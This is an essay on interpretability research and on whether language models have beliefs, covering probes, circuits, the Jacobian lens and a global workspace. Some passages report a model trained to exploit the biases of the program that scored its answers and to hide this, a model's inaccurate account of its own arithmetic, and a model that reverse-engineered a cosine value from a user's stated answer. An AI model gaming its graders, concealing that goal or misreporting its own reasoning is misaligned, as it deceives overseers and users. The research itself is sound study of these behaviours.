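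In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to the objection that a model only predicts text. They distinguish a system's goal from the way it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, yet people believe many truths. Similarly, a network might keep track of what is true because that improves its predictions.

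### Probes, features and circuits

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network they trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes identified which pieces were on which squares. This showed that the information was present in the network's activity, but not that the network used it. Dennett's sheik likewise couldn't use the information in an encyclopedia he possessed, because he couldn't read it. However, when researchers changed the network's activity to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board, which suggests that it did use the information.

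Most artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label individually. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the same activity in terms of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In a 2024 Anthropic study that Chalmers discusses, the second network had 34 million units, with about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although the researchers relied on Claude to interpret them.

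A circuit is a group of features that produce an output by acting on one another. To find circuits, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in which 30 million features replaced the neurons. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas features activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly.

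Lindsey and colleagues traced the copy, so their result was only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". An intervention like this is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the internal state affects the answer. But the technique guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the network, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

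### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the exact last digit using something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

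When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They propose that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

We would predict 95 from the intentional stance whichever method the model used, just as Dennett could predict his mathematicians' answers. The method would matter if the answer were wrong. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model might also answer 85 if its estimate were near 87 instead of 92, but reminding it to carry would not correct the estimate.

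The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in texts that contain no sums, such as a list of references that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives the year volume 36 came out, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This showed that one part does the same job in very different tasks. They don't yet know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

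### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it did not improvise most of the line and select a rhyme only at the end, although a model that writes one token at a time could have done so.

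Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". These features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the original line. In a sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans, in the modest sense that a feature representing a later word affects the words before it. Such features appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may improvise the others, or the method may miss some plans.

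### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers for token t at that layer, and h_final,t′ is the final list for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list would change the second. They average it over a thousand prompts, to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to lead to in one text. Applying J_ℓ to a state and converting the result into a score for every token gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

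One prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component with the corresponding "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions, and the new answer ranked first 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

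The "spider" component might have worked only because it already contained some trace of the number 8. This was checked by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that did not contain the language's name. They then replaced the "Spanish" component with the "French" one while the model processed the question.

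| Task | Usual response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model used the state that the lens read as "Spanish" to name the language and draw conclusions from it, but not to write in it, so writing Spanish must depend on something else in the network. Someone who only read the model's states might have concluded that it used the same piece of knowledge in all these tasks, because the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in each.

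In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The components it picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity. Swaps worked much better for countries than for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may locate them incorrectly.

### What a label borrows

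Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model misleads someone, and they label it "deception". If they use the label to explain the lie, they take out a loan of intelligence, because the explanation relies on our own understanding of deception. To repay the loan, they would have to show what activates the feature and what later parts of the network do with it, without assuming that any of those parts understands lying. Applying this idea to features extends Dennett's 1971 argument, and Lindsey and colleagues do not describe their own work in these terms.

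Chalmers raises a similar doubt about a feature labelled "sycophancy". The feature is active when the model flatters someone, but a person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. A "deception" feature could likewise respond to any story about spies and have little to do with whether the model is lying.

Lindsey and colleagues have repaid part of the loan of intelligence for "known entity" features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They found that "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for Michael Jordan activate the "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Nothing suppresses them for Batkin. This circuit is simpler than the internal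 check of the model's knowledge that the label "known entity" suggests. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This also explains a mistake that we wouldn't have predicted from the intentional stance. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to activate some "known entity" features, although the model couldn't name one of his papers. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

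The explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

A correct label may also explain less than it seems to. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that another team had trained to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. They found features for these biases, and suppressing those features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse after a poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, which also exploited one of the biases, the recommendation came mostly from ordinary recipe features. Training seems to have given the model a habit of recommending chocolate that depended only weakly on the goal of exploiting the biases.

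### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy: the state mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: if it marks a sentence as true, it marks the denial as false, and it gives the same verdict when someone rephrases the sentence.
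- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

A state can meet each condition to varying degrees, and meeting one is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were trained on sentences without negations and seemed to distinguish true sentences from false ones. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly as consistent as one that tracked the truth.

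To illustrate use, they imagine a model advising someone on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably using that state. Most cases are harder because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for advising them honestly, so we can't say how changing a belief should change the model's answer unless we know what the model is trying to do.

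Many theories of belief, including Dennett's, don't require any such internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this but recommend looking inside the model because its behaviour is limited evidence. They argued, for example, that offering a model bets doesn't work because it can't receive the money. Smolin and Wilder later found that the strongest models were consistent about hypothetical bets, so this argument was too pessimistic.

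There could still be disagreement about what to say if no state meets the conditions. For example, a model might track the truth in a different way for each of fifty subjects. Dennett could call it a believer if its behaviour was predictable enough. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. Such a model would be of little help to someone looking for a lie detector that works on every subject.

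### From concepts to thoughts

Even a perfect list of a model's active concepts would leave out much of what we want to know. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the model's attitude to it might be belief, desire or supposition. Chalmers calls the attempt to find both the propositions and the attitudes "propositional interpretability".

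His long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

Existing methods give only pieces of such a log. Researchers have located a state in a language model that seemed to represent the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and edited the model to represent the tower as being in Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. But when the researchers started a sentence about Rome having a tower, the model didn't go on to name the Eiffel Tower. Another method can recover simple facts, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only in an artificial setting with a few kinds of fact. Models that write out their reasoning already produce something like a thought log, but it may be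 wrong, as Claude's account of how it added numbers was.

Chalmers divides the evidence for what a state represents into information (what causes the state) and use (what the state causes). Repaying a loan of intelligence requires both kinds of evidence, although Chalmers is asking what a state means, not how to explain intelligence without assuming it. A thought log would not repay the loan by itself, because it would contain only beliefs and goals. Chalmers also suggests "mechanism logging", which would begin the repayment by recording the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude.

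Chalmers places Dennett's intentional stance in a behaviourist tradition that has gradually gone out of favour. That description fits the stance but not Dennett's loan of intelligence argument, which concerns how a system's parts work.

### Workspaces and unpaid loans

The newest dispute concerns the word "workspace" in Gurnee and colleagues' title. In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where many of them can use it. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited from outside experts. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions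 with an Anthropic researcher while Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their paper, partly in response to the exchange.

*J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, says that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this either. They also concede that the comparison with the brain is loose, because they found no clearly separate specialised processes and because information within a single pass goes from the first layer to the last without looping back.

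Dennett would ask who reads a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this by finding that the states the lens identifies connect unusually widely with the weights of later components. A component "reads" such a state by multiplying numbers, so it doesn't need to understand anything. What most of those components then do is still unexplained.

Language models run without homunculi in the sense that every step is arithmetic that researchers can inspect. But someone who knows only the arithmetic is like Nozick's Martians, who can calculate everything and still miss the pattern. For the chess program, we could also describe every level between the circuits and the move. Researchers can now describe a few of these intermediate levels for language models, and the account of how a model adds 36 and 59 is among the most complete.

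Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. It doesn't explain why attention picks out one part of a text and not another. In one case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had already got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it had reached by dividing the user's answer by 5. Lindsey and colleagues could trace this division, but could not explain why the model had used the user's answer.
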